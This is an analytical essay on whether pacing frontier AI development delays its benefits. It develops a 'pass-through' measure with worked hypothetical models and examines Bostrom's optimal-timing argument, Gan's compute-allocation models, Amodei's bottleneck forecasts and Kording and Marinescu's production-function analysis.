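# Does faster frontier AI development bring its promised benefits sooner?

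## What a delay at the frontier would and would not postpone

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models at a given date. Only a few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and during 2026 many of the people who run or work for those companies began to ask for slower progress. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary, which is much less than asking for a pause. "Pacing" became the common term for deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capability without stopping it.

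Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for slower capability gains now, hoping to gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. President Trump refused within days, calling the warnings a hoax and saying that the United States had to keep its lead over China, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. On 30 November Amodei published an outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay the same day proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

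Everyone in this dispute accepts that slowing down might have downsides. In September Amodei wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth, and in November he added that it could reduce poverty. If better models bring these benefits, delaying the models by a month seems to delay the benefits by a month too. But the dispute has mostly been about danger and China. The benefits are one of Amodei's three reasons for rejecting an outright stop, along with his fear that authoritarian states would build advanced AI first and his belief that companies can build it safely. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wanted him to say whether he would still object if every relevant party joined the pause. In that case the worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply, and the objection would depend much more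 on the benefits.

How much the benefits should count in favour of faster development depends on how far a delay would postpone them. Guthmann (2026) raised that question in a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, and said he had not seen great analysis of it. He asked how much lower growth would be after one year, or after five, if frontier training stopped but plenty of other work continued, such as fine-tuning existing models, improving the software around them, running data centres more efficiently and building new kinds of company.

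### From a trained model to a benefit

A trained model has to go through several stages before it helps patients. Suppose a model could spot early kidney disease in routine blood tests. Its developer has to test it and then release it, perhaps to selected customers first. Another company turns it into a product that can read the formats hospital laboratories use, and shows a regulator that it works. Adoption follows when hospitals buy the product and doctors start using it. Even then, the product does little until the hospital changes its practice, because staff have to call in patients with worrying results and the clinic needs free appointments for them. The outcome, fewer people on dialysis, comes some years later because kidneys fail slowly.

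The chain from release to product, adoption, changed practice and outcome varies enormously in length. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a letter from the tax office gets through all of it in a minute. A new drug takes far longer, because chemists must make the molecule and doctors must test it on patients before anyone can sell it. For a nurse in a poor rural district, the slow part may be getting a reliable phone connection or a version of the product in her patients' language.

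In AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide the same chain more coarsely, into AI methods, applications and adoption. They argue that the three move on different timescales, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. That forecast is contested, but the division is useful even to someone who rejects the forecast, because a delay at the frontier directly affects only methods.

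Some of the steps that lead to a benefit do not need the new model. While the developer is still training it, a hospital can tidy its records and hire clinic staff, and a regulator can write rules. Records, staff, trial patients, laboratory machines and permission are complementary inputs, which intelligence needs to produce a result. The diffusion lag is the time between a technology becoming available and its wide, productive use. Because this lag is often long, released models at any moment could do a good deal that nobody yet uses them for. This unused capability, which many writers call capability overhang, is why IFP, the Institute for Progress in Washington, sees "huge value" in spreading existing models.

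### Pauses, slower progress and late releases

Frontier delay is how much later a given level of capability arrives than it otherwise would have, which can differ from the length of a pause. Under the simplest option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the US government would order a temporary halt to improving frontier models. Companies could comply by devoting all their computing power to inference (running existing models for customers). AI Futures Project expects that companies might use the pause to generate training data for later, and that human engineers would keep making inference more efficient. So a twelve-month pause might delay later models by less than twelve months. It could also delay them by more if teams scatter and take time to start up again.

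A slower pace works differently because it delays distant capabilities more than near ones. If progress ran at half speed from today, a capability that was one year away would arrive one year late, and one that was four years away would arrive four years late. Benefits that need only a slightly better model would therefore be delayed much less than those that need a vastly better one.

The details of a rule can tilt this further. One of AI Futures Project's options would oblige companies to spend at least, say, 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on openly published safety research. Another would let them use only models at least nine months old for AI research and development. The group's modelling suggests that the nine-month rule would allow faster progress than the computing shares at lower levels of capability and slower progress at higher ones. For someone waiting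 on a modest improvement, then, the nine-month rule is probably the gentler of the two. (The shares have a compensating attraction, in that they free chips for serving existing models.)

Amodei recommends a similar "speed limit", under which a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build its successors, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Over four generations of models, a 14-day wait adds up to eight weeks and a 90-day wait to about a year. These totals are upper bounds on the direct delay, since researchers keep working with the older model in the meantime.

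When only public access is delayed, the capability exists on schedule but people outside the company cannot use it. Global News reports that Anthropic put back the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, delayed the full internal deployment of another, and paused the general release of new frontier models. Only the pre-training delay necessarily sets back the frontier. The pause in general release may affect a patient or a small business most, because they cannot use a model that is available only inside the company. The dates of public access and internal use can also move in opposite directions. AI Futures Project points out that under its nine-month rule the public would probably get a new model before the developer's own researchers could use it for AI research.

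Some newer proposals don't fix the length of the delay. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to agree on capability limits and not cross them until their ability to monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that part of Amodei's plan for legislation is similar. Regulators would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, though he gives no values for the thresholds. Under rules like these, the delay could last several years or not happen at all, depending on how the safety work goes.

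IFP proposes that if automated AI research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to move staff and computing power out of the riskiest research and into either safety work or spreading and applying AI. Frontier development would then slow while some of the later steps needed to deliver its benefits sped up, which is why IFP argues that pacing need not slow innovation overall. Whether that would happen is an empirical question, but the proposal shows that "slower AI" and "later benefits" are separate claims.

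### Pass-through

Pass-through is the number of months a benefit is postponed for each month of frontier delay. A pass-through of 1 means the benefit is postponed by as long as the frontier is, and 0 means it isn't postponed at all. Three hypothetical cases show what raises or lowers pass-through, and their numbers are not estimates.

**Another input is late.** Let F be the date of the model, a the time the model's own work takes, C the date when some other necessary input is ready, and b the time everything afterwards takes. The benefit arrives at

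max(F + a, C) + b.

Suppose the model arrives in year 2 and takes one year to design a drug, so the design is ready in year 3. The clinics that will run the trial are not ready until year 5. Trials and approval then take six years, and patients get the drug in year 11. Delaying the model by one year would not delay the drug, because the design would be ready in year 4, still before the clinics. Delaying the model by three years would delay the drug by one year, to year 12, because the design would not be ready until year 6, a year after the clinics.

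| Frontier delay | Drug arrives | Time lost | Average pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | year 11 | none | – |
| 1 year | year 11 | none | 0 |
| 2 years | year 11 | none | 0 |
| 3 years | year 12 | 1 year | 0.33 |
| 5 years | year 14 | 3 years | 0.6 |
| 10 years | year 19 | 8 years | 0.8 |

The first two years of delay would not postpone the drug, because its design would have gone unused for those two years anyway. Each further year of delay would postpone it by a full year. A six-month delay would therefore have no effect on when the drug arrives, while a five-year delay would postpone it by three years. A single pass-through figure can mislead because it hides this difference, and people who disagree about how much a delay matters may have different lengths of delay in mind.

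In practice nobody knows C. Suppose the clinics could be ready at any time between year 1 and year 9, with each date equally likely. There is then a one-in-four chance that they are ready before the design is, in which case even a short delay of the model postpones the drug. Averaged over all the possible dates, a one-year delay of the model postpones the drug by a little under four months. The six years of trials in this example, b, do not reduce that figure, because they come after the model's work and start later if that work is late. The average is less than a year because something else might have held up the start of the trials anyway.

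The formula also treats C as a fixed date. If the clinics start preparing only when they see a promising design, delaying F also delays C, and the slack disappears.

**Adoption starts at release.** If no part of adoption can begin before release, delaying a model by a year shifts its whole adoption curve by a year, however slow diffusion is. Suppose a model reaches half of its eventual users 20 years after release. Releasing it in year 3 instead of year 2 moves that halfway mark from year 22 to year 23. Pass-through is 1 at every point on the curve, and it would still be 1 if the lag were 50 years.

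A long adoption lag changes when people feel the loss from a delay. Suppose adoption would rise in a straight line from nobody to everybody over ten years, but it starts a year late. Hardly anyone notices in the first few months. For most of the rise, a tenth of the eventual users are missing at any given moment. Added up until everyone has adopted, the shortfall still equals one full year of benefit at complete adoption.

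A long lag therefore does not by itself mean that a delay at the frontier would postpone benefits only slightly. That depends on whether the lag runs after frontier progress or alongside it. Suppose an organisation needs eight years to put its records in order and retrain its staff. If it starts when the new model comes out in year 2, it finishes in year 10, and a one-year delay to the model pushes that to year 11. If it starts today, with models it can already buy, it finishes in year 8 whether the new model comes out in year 2 or year 3. The lag is eight years in both cases, but pass-through is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, where the preparation holds up the benefits as the late clinics did. Which case better describes real hospitals and firms depends on how much of what they learn from one model carries over to the next.

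**Ordinary progress continues.** Both cases so far treat the model's contribution as something nobody could do without it. Often people could, only more slowly. Suppose a goal needs N more years of work at the ordinary pace, and that from date F onwards AI multiplies the pace by r. By then people have done F years' worth of the work, and they finish at

F + (N − F)/r.

Put the model back by d years, and people do another d years of ordinary work while they wait, work that would have taken d/r years with AI. The finish slips by d − d/r, so pass-through is 1 − 1/r. (This holds as long as they don't reach the goal before the model arrives.)

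If 20 years of work remain and a model released in year 2 makes all of it ten times faster, the work ends in year 3.8. Delaying the model by one year moves the end to year 4.7, which is 0.9 years later. If the model makes the work only 1.5 times faster, the same delay moves the end from year 14 to about year 14.3, which is four months later.

The same calculation applies to economic growth. If AI raised a country's growth in income per head from 2% a year to 3%, a one-year delay would postpone any given later level of income by about four months. If AI raised growth to 20%, the same delay would postpone it by almost eleven months. Pass-through approaches 1 only as r becomes very large, so on this model, someone who thinks AI will speed research up modestly cannot consistently hold that each month of delay sets research back by nearly a month.

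Guthmann's scenario requires one adjustment, because a halt in frontier training leaves existing models in place. Work during the delay continues at the pace people can manage with those models, not the pace of a world without AI. If existing models already multiply the ordinary pace by s, pass-through becomes 1 − s/r. Suppose the next models would triple the ordinary pace of some line of work. A year's delay then postpones its results by four months if existing models have already doubled that pace, and by eight months if they haven't changed it.

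## The view that every month of delay costs a month of benefits

The simplest view of delay assumes a pass-through of 1, meaning that each month of delay in AI development delays the benefits by a month, and it counts the loss in lives. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, put this view bluntly in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are a form of murder. He states this as a belief and doesn't estimate how many lives AI would have saved or how soon.

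Milder versions appeared during the 2026 debate. *La paradoja de frenar la IA*, a column in the Colombian newspaper El Espectador, pointed to Anthropic's partnership with the drug maker Novo Nordisk and argued that delaying the technology also delays some of its benefits. It added that harm done by an AI makes headlines, but nobody lists a drug discovered three years late among the victims of a regulation. This is a problem for anyone who judges a pause by its visible effects. Some people who are open to pacing also accept that delay can postpone benefits. Fist and Khan, two policy analysts at IFP, write in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that nobody should take slowing AI lightly, because advances could bring new cures and abundant robotic labour.

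None of these writers works out how much a given delay in the model would delay the drug. To show that each month of delay in the model delays the benefits by a full month, and not just that some benefits come later, they would have to explain what happens between the model and the cure.

### Bostrom's risky operation

The most careful argument for haste comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one of the first people to study AI as a threat to human survival. By September 2026 he was worried about the pendulum swinging too far the other way, according to the Hindustan Times column *Will the AI frenzy add up to anything?* *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks superintelligence could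 devise cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful health, and that without it everyone now alive will die at roughly the usual age.

He counts only the interests of people who already exist. If future generations also count, the answer may be very different. He cites his own 2003 work showing that even very long delays can be worthwhile when they lower the risk of extinction.

His first calculation allows only two choices, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, and someone who faced that risk forever would live another 1,400 years on average. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone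 at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, whenever x is below about 97%.

Waiting is usually possible, though, and safety research can make a later launch less dangerous. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at the present rate until the launch, which is 2.5% a year if they have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, the death rate drops to a very low level. The chance of catastrophe falls by a fixed proportion each year before the launch, so each year of waiting reduces the risk by less than the year before. A 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year drops by two percentage points in the first year and by 1.3 points in the fifth.

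Let P be the chance that a launch ends in catastrophe, k the rate at which safety work reduces it, m₀ the death rate before launch and m₁ the death rate after a successful one. Bostrom's assumptions imply that the best time to launch is when

kP + m₁ = m₀(1 − P).

The left side is the gain from waiting slightly longer. Most of that gain comes from the lower chance of catastrophe, and the small term m₁ stands for the ordinary life people enjoy in the meantime. The right side is the loss from waiting, which is the chance of dying just before a launch that would have succeeded. If the risk falls by 10% a year, the two sides balance at a risk of about 19%. Someone who puts today's risk at 20% should wait about eight months, and someone who puts it at 15% should launch immediately.

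These are some of the waiting times Bostrom gives:

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 6.8 months | 8.2 months |
| 20% | none | 8.1 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting for safety work is usually of little use if the work achieves almost nothing, and a short wait is enough if it progresses very fast. Long waits make sense when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, or when the initial risk is extreme.

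Other assumptions change these figures. For a 20% risk that falls by a tenth a year, the wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years if people discount the future at 3% a year. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life before it, they shouldn't wait at all. If, in addition, extra years matter less to people who already have many, the wait is 1.1 years.

The size of the medical benefit matters more than any of these. Bostrom also considers a superintelligence that adds only 20 years to the average life, perhaps because ageing proves hard to treat. The highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice then falls from 97% to 33%, and the wait given by the timing equation grows from eight months to almost 11 years. So the urgency comes largely from the prospect of 1,400-year lives, and someone who expects only a big improvement in ordinary medicine should be willing to wait much longer.

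For many settings of the model, Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. He favours a late pause because, once he divides development into phases, a month of waiting can improve safety more near the end than at the start. He also warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. If a pause comes too early, for instance, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one when it would help. A month's pause before deployment still delays the benefit to patients as much as a month lost in training, because their death rate in the model falls only at deployment.

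In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he calls it "plausible" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. In the version on his website, he calls this "clear".

### The time between launch and cures

Bostrom's basic model assumes that death rates fall on the day of a successful launch, although somebody would still have to make the new treatments, test them and get them to eight billion people. A natural objection is that this would take years, so a slightly later launch could hardly matter.

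But if the lag between launch and cures is fixed, delaying the launch delays the cures by the same amount, just as releasing a model later shifts its whole adoption curve, however slow. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year. If cures followed the launch at once, postponing it from 2035 to 2036 would mean failing to prevent most of the deaths in 2035. If cures took ten years to arrive, the same delay would mean failing to prevent most of the deaths in 2045. The delay would lead to about as many deaths in either case, though they would be the deaths of different people, ten years later.

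The lag makes little difference in Bostrom's accounting because he counts only people alive today, so pointing out that clinical trials are slow doesn't answer his argument. With a ten-year lag, over a fifth of those people die before any cure arrives, even if the launch is immediate. Each year of delay still means that one in 40 of those who would have lived to see a cure die before it arrives. Adding the ten years to his equations lowers the highest acceptable risk in the now-or-never choice from 97% to 96% and lengthens the eight-month wait to nine months.

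The result changes if something else would delay the cures anyway, as the late clinics delayed the hypothetical drug. Suppose manufacturers need five more years to build the plants for rejuvenation treatments, whatever happens in AI. In the case where the best wait in Bostrom's model was eight months, it would become five years, because researchers could use the time to work on safety and an earlier launch would save nobody from old age.

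Bostrom could reply that a superintelligence would get the plants built sooner. He describes such cures as "realistic and imminent with superintelligence guiding our science", which suggests that he expects it to remove most obstacles of this kind. If it did, the plants' completion date would depend on the launch date, and delaying the launch would again delay the cures by the same amount of time.

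Bostrom's basic model also makes delay look more harmful by holding death rates constant until the launch, which assumes that neither ordinary medicine nor earlier AI systems will save additional lives in the meantime. A later part of the paper does explore rising life expectancy without advanced AI. He also acknowledges that there may be a long series of advances and deployments rather than a single launch, and he expects the argument to apply in that case too. Delay would probably still cause a loss, but the loss may be smaller, because patients who already benefit from one system lose only the improvement when its successor is late.

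### What finishing earlier is worth to customers

A company that slows down has to decide what to do with its chips in the meantime, but Bostrom's model doesn't include chips. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published several models in November 2026 that do. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models one AI company through a "takeoff period", which starts with an AI that can fully automate software engineering and ends with one that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months, and the company puts 50% of its computing power, or compute, into capability research, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

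When capability research slows, customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that the company will no longer need once the research period ends. How much they lose by waiting for the chips depends on whether those chips can serve customers. If they all can, customers go from 45% of the compute to 95% as soon as the company finishes. Gan values the service in proportion to the square root of the compute behind it, so this raises its value by about 45%. If the company finishes a month late, customers therefore lose the equivalent of a little under half a month of the service they already had, in addition to what they lose by waiting for better models. If none of the chips can be reused, they lose only the improvement in quality for that month.

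Gan uses this difference to ask where a company should find compute for extra safety research. It could take the compute from customers, which keeps every capability on schedule but gives people less service now, or from capability research, which causes a delay. In his baseline, taking it from customers harms them less overall if their share after completion would be above 63.5%. Below that, taking it from capability research is at least as good.

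Gan finds in his baseline that a gradual transfer of the freed chips makes an early finish more valuable, because finishing earlier brings every stage of the transfer forward. This resembles a fixed lag between launch and cures, which also starts only when the AI is ready.

A delay sacrifices much less benefit if the capacity to serve customers grows on a fixed schedule. When none of the research chips can be reused to serve customers, customers keep their 45% of the company's compute. The total doubles every six months, whether or not the company has finished its research. A delay therefore leaves customers with the same computing power in any given month, and they lose only the better model that would have been running on it.

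There is some evidence for both cases. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and states that demand has historically exceeded capacity. That would make the freed chips valuable to customers. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that it could end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure that no longer suits its needs. Gan also reports that at least 73% of the compute spending in one frontier company's 2026 accounts went on something other than paying customers. He finds that slowing research is the cheaper source when the research share is above 64%, even if customers could use every chip it frees. But the 73% must include some safety research and internal use, so the share for capability research could be below 64%.

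Growing compute also makes it easier to catch up. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) points out that a company that starts a year late has four times as many chips as it would have had a year earlier, so it can repeat the original research schedule with one eighth of its compute instead of half and give the rest to customers or safety. Cutting research compute also delays the finish less than proportionally. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates that a company that cuts research from 50% of its compute to 25% finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18.

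The paper on deadlines also estimates the losses from longer delays. At the baseline productivity of safety research, the policy of its kind with the smallest loss has the company spend its first 7.5 months on safety alone and then follow the original research schedule. Customers lose 4.1% of the value of five years of service, although 7.5 months is an eighth of that time. Chips keep arriving during the delay, so most of the five-year value comes late in the period and survives. Under a stricter policy, designed for the case where safety research is much less productive, customers lose 13% of the five-year value. They get nothing in the first two years, so the five-year percentage understates the loss to someone who needs help in the second year.

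Gan's model of competing companies implies a far longer delay. In the model, three racing companies take 18 months to get through the takeoff period, and a common limit on their research would extend this to 69 months. But that limit maximises the companies' own expected payoffs, which include their interest in avoiding catastrophe but not their customers' losses. The model therefore can't show that the extra 51 months would be worth it to the public.

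All these results come from scenarios whose main inputs nobody has measured. The 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed are judgments from an example by the AI Futures Project, which itself describes risk assessment as subjective. Gan fits the productivity of safety research to another figure in that example. He assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research, and that research is ten times as fast with an AI from the end of the period as with one from the beginning. Six months is roughly how long training compute has taken to double since the early 2010s, but we can only guess whether that growth will continue. The square-root value of service is also an assumption.

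The models also leave out much of what people hope to get from faster AI. They count only "services", meaning the answers, code and other work that customers receive each month. If a better AI model leads a customer to a drug that reaches patients eight years later, the calculation doesn't include the drug. The results therefore support the claim that finishing early is worth a lot to customers when it frees chip capacity they could not otherwise have, but they don't estimate pass-through for cures.

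### What has to be missing

Kumar (2026), chief executive of Cognizant, which sells technology services to businesses, published an opinion piece with two colleagues in TIME on 28 September. Its title, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, suggests a direct case for speed. According to a summary in the company's newsletter, Cognizant's *AI Builder Brief* (2026), the three oppose a coordinated pause at the frontier and think AI's future lies in networks of specialised agents under firm controls, with no single all-powerful system. Kumar adds in the newsletter that slowing the frontier "won't make us safer", and he advises companies to begin where they can measure what the AI does and to build in controls before expanding its use.

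As summarised, this argument is about safety and how businesses should deploy AI. It contains no estimate of what patients or customers would lose from a delay. According to the newsletter, "capability isn't the bottleneck anymore" for people who build AI products, because they lack structure. Cognizant has a commercial interest in that opinion, since companies pay it to fit AI into their operations. But if the opinion is right, those companies would lose little from getting the next frontier model a few months late.

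A month's delay in frontier AI postpones a benefit by a full month only if frontier capability is the last missing input, so that neither preparation nor ordinary progress could bring the benefit closer during the delay.

Bostrom's superintelligence nearly meets this condition by assumption, since he imagines an AI that could provide most of what was still missing. The next few frontier models will be much less powerful, and whether they are the last missing input depends on the benefit. A mathematician stuck on a proof may need only a better model, but a hospital whose departments cannot read each other's records has to solve that problem first.

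## Amodei's view: intelligence helps until something else runs short

Amodei made his argument for AI's potential in October 2024, two years before he called for pacing. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he estimated how fast AI could cure diseases and reduce poverty, and tried to work out which problems a more intelligent system would solve quickly and which would be held up by a lack of something else. Zvi complains that Amodei opens his later essays with AI's great potential but asserts it more than he argues for it.

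Amodei's estimate begins with "powerful AI", his term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can direct laboratory equipment through a computer. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He argues that such a system would not transform the world within days, because somebody would still have to build hardware and wait for experiments, but he also rejects the idea that it would add very little.

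To find a position between these, he borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force with 100 planes and 60 pilots gains a lot by hiring 40 more pilots, but the next 40 would have nothing to fly. Amodei wants people to ask about the marginal returns to intelligence, meaning how much more they get done when they add intelligence and leave everything else unchanged.

He lists five things that can run short:

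- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and scientists often need the result of one experiment before they can design the next. A project such as a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum duration that no amount of intelligence can shorten.
- **Data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories, but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors compound. If errors double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a forecast by only about ten days.
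- **Constraints from humans.** These include laws on clinical trials, people's habits and the behaviour of governments. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum of energy.

Of these limits, only physical laws are absolute, and Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around many of the others in time. An AI might develop experiments on cells in a dish that replace those on live animals, help build a bigger particle accelerator, or design clinical trials that need fewer patients. He therefore expects other inputs to limit AI heavily at first and less later.

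Showing that a bottleneck exists isn't enough to show that delaying a new model would do less harm. As with the plants for rejuvenation treatments in Bostrom's case, a bottleneck reduces the harm only if the new model would not have cleared it sooner.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei, who trained as a biologist, makes his most definite forecast about biology. He thinks a few discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field, and that about one arrives each year. Most are tools for measuring or changing living things. His examples include CRISPR gene editing, cheap genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines, and CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He guesses that scientists could make such discoveries at least ten times as often if there were many more talented researchers. Powerful AI would supply that talent, and 50 to 100 years of biological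 progress would then fit into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century".

The forecast depends on skill being what limits these discoveries, and he gives three reasons to think it is. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people more than once, which he takes as evidence of skill rather than luck or long searches. Many of the discoveries could also have been made years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. And the successful projects were often cheap afterthoughts, which suggests to him that ingenuity mattered more than money.

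These signs support him only partly. Researchers who make one great discovery also get better laboratories, more money and their pick of students, so their later successes may not come from skill alone. In the history of mRNA vaccines, which he uses as another example of needless delay, the shortage was arguably of support rather than intelligence. Somebody already had the idea, but by his account the scientific community failed to back it. A million brilliant virtual biologists might meet the same problem when they asked for laboratory time. A list of successful cheap projects also leaves out the ones that failed, so it can't show how often ingenuity on a small budget succeeds.

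Amodei's headline figure also depends heavily on a claim he makes in one sentence, that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. If it does, a tenfold rise in discoveries makes the whole field move ten times as fast. If the discoveries account for only half of progress and the other half continues at its old pace, the field moves 5.5 times as fast, and a decade brings 55 years of progress instead of 100, which would still be astonishing.

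Amodei stops at tenfold because experiments take time and some discoveries must wait for others. He is very sceptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because too many things would have to work at the first attempt, including animal experiments and the design of new laboratory equipment. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. If that took 10 years, both cases would mean moving a hundred times as fast as today, but the longer period leaves time for several rounds of experiments, and AI can run many lines of research side by side once each has the time it needs. His limit therefore sets a minimum wait without capping how much gets done by the end of it.

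Amodei argues that much of the slowness of clinical trials comes from testing drugs that barely work. A trial needs enough patients to distinguish a drug's benefit from chance, and that number falls with the square of the benefit's size, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. He thinks a very effective drug could go from start to finish in about a year. Treatments for ageing are harder to test because ageing takes decades, and he concedes that scientists might double the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 year timeframe without yet being able to tell.

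Some of his forecasts go beyond what a century of ordinary progress would achieve. He notes that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year and thinks a reduction of 95% or more is possible. But at 2% a year, the death rate would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a century. He admits that he had no rigorous method for making the list of forecasts and suggests that a group of specialists should write a better one.

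### The economists' version

Economists describe shortages of this kind with a production function, a formula that gives output for any combination of inputs. In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, Kording and Marinescu (2025) divide the economy into an intelligence part, which covers whatever people can do remotely, and a physical part, which covers everything that needs a body, a machine or a place. AI could improve a school's teaching materials, for example, but the school also needs teachers in classrooms, and better materials help less and less if nobody adds teachers.

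Their formula belongs to a family with a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that one number fixes how easily one input can stand in for the other. In its simplest form,

Y = (½I^ρ + ½P^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where Y is output, I is intelligence, P is physical capacity and ρ sets how replaceable they are. Choosing ρ = −1 makes them hard to replace and gives

Y = 2/(1/I + 1/P).

One can read this as a research project with a year of thinking and a year of experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 1.1 years instead of 2, and the pace of research rises from 1 to 1.82. If it makes the thinking a hundred times as fast, the pace rises only to 1.98. The pace can never reach 2, however capable the AI becomes, because the experiments still take a year. If the thinking were ten times as fast and the experiments twice as fast, the pace would rise to 3.33. Charles Jones,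 an economist at Stanford, calls such inputs weak links because the scarcest one holds back the rest.

The formula also gives a pass-through, by the same reasoning as for ordinary progress.

| What the delayed model does | Experiments | Pace before and after | Lost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises I from 1 to 10 | ordinary speed | 1 to 1.82 | 5.4 months |
| Raises I from 1 to 100 | ordinary speed | 1 to 1.98 | 5.9 months |
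| Raises I from 10 to 100 | ordinary speed | 1.82 to 1.98 | 1 month |
| Raises I from 1 to 10 | double speed | 1.33 to 3.33 | 7.2 months |

If a tenfold AI already exists, delaying the next tenfold improvement by a year delays the benefits by one month, so the first big improvement is the one worth hurrying for. The last row shows that a delay to the model sets the benefits back further when laboratories are faster, because a good model can do more with faster laboratories.

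Suppose the laboratories will double their speed a year from now, whatever happens in AI. Having the tenfold model during that year would add the equivalent of 0.82 years of ordinary research. A team that gets the model only after the laboratories have improved can make up that work in about three months. A year's delay in getting the model therefore postpones the final result by about three months, compared with 5.4 months if the laboratories never improve.

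Kording and Marinescu reach a similar conclusion about policy. Their paper is mostly about wages, which in their baseline simulation rise and then fall as AI takes over more intelligence tasks. They suggest slowing automation while investing in physical capital. They say slower automation sacrifices growth, but less of it when the returns to intelligence are already flattening.

Their conclusion depends heavily on ρ. If intelligence could fully replace physical inputs (ρ = 1), a tenfold AI would raise output to 5.5 and a hundredfold AI to 50.5. They base their value of ρ on the figure for labour and capital in manufacturing, and nobody knows whether it suits a laboratory run by powerful AI. They also cite evidence that extra intelligence has had diminishing returns so far. For example, people with very high IQs are not proportionately more successful, and as the number of researchers has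 grown, each has contributed less. That evidence is a weak guide to powerful AI because it concerns humans, who can't copy themselves or work at a hundred times normal speed as such an AI could.

In the simple formula, faster thinking alone can at most double the pace of research, so Amodei's tenfold speed-up is impossible. A tenfold speed-up requires that the work AI cannot speed up take no more than a tenth of the original time. For example, if AI can speed up work that takes 95% of the time, and does it 19 times as fast, research as a whole becomes ten times as fast. For a hundredfold speed-up of a single project, the work AI cannot speed up would have to take less than 1% of the time. Amodei has in mind a system that also designs the experiments and invents quicker ones, so he can reasonably count some laboratory time as time AI can shorten. He differs from Kording and Marinescu mainly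 over whether AI can speed up nine tenths of all research time.

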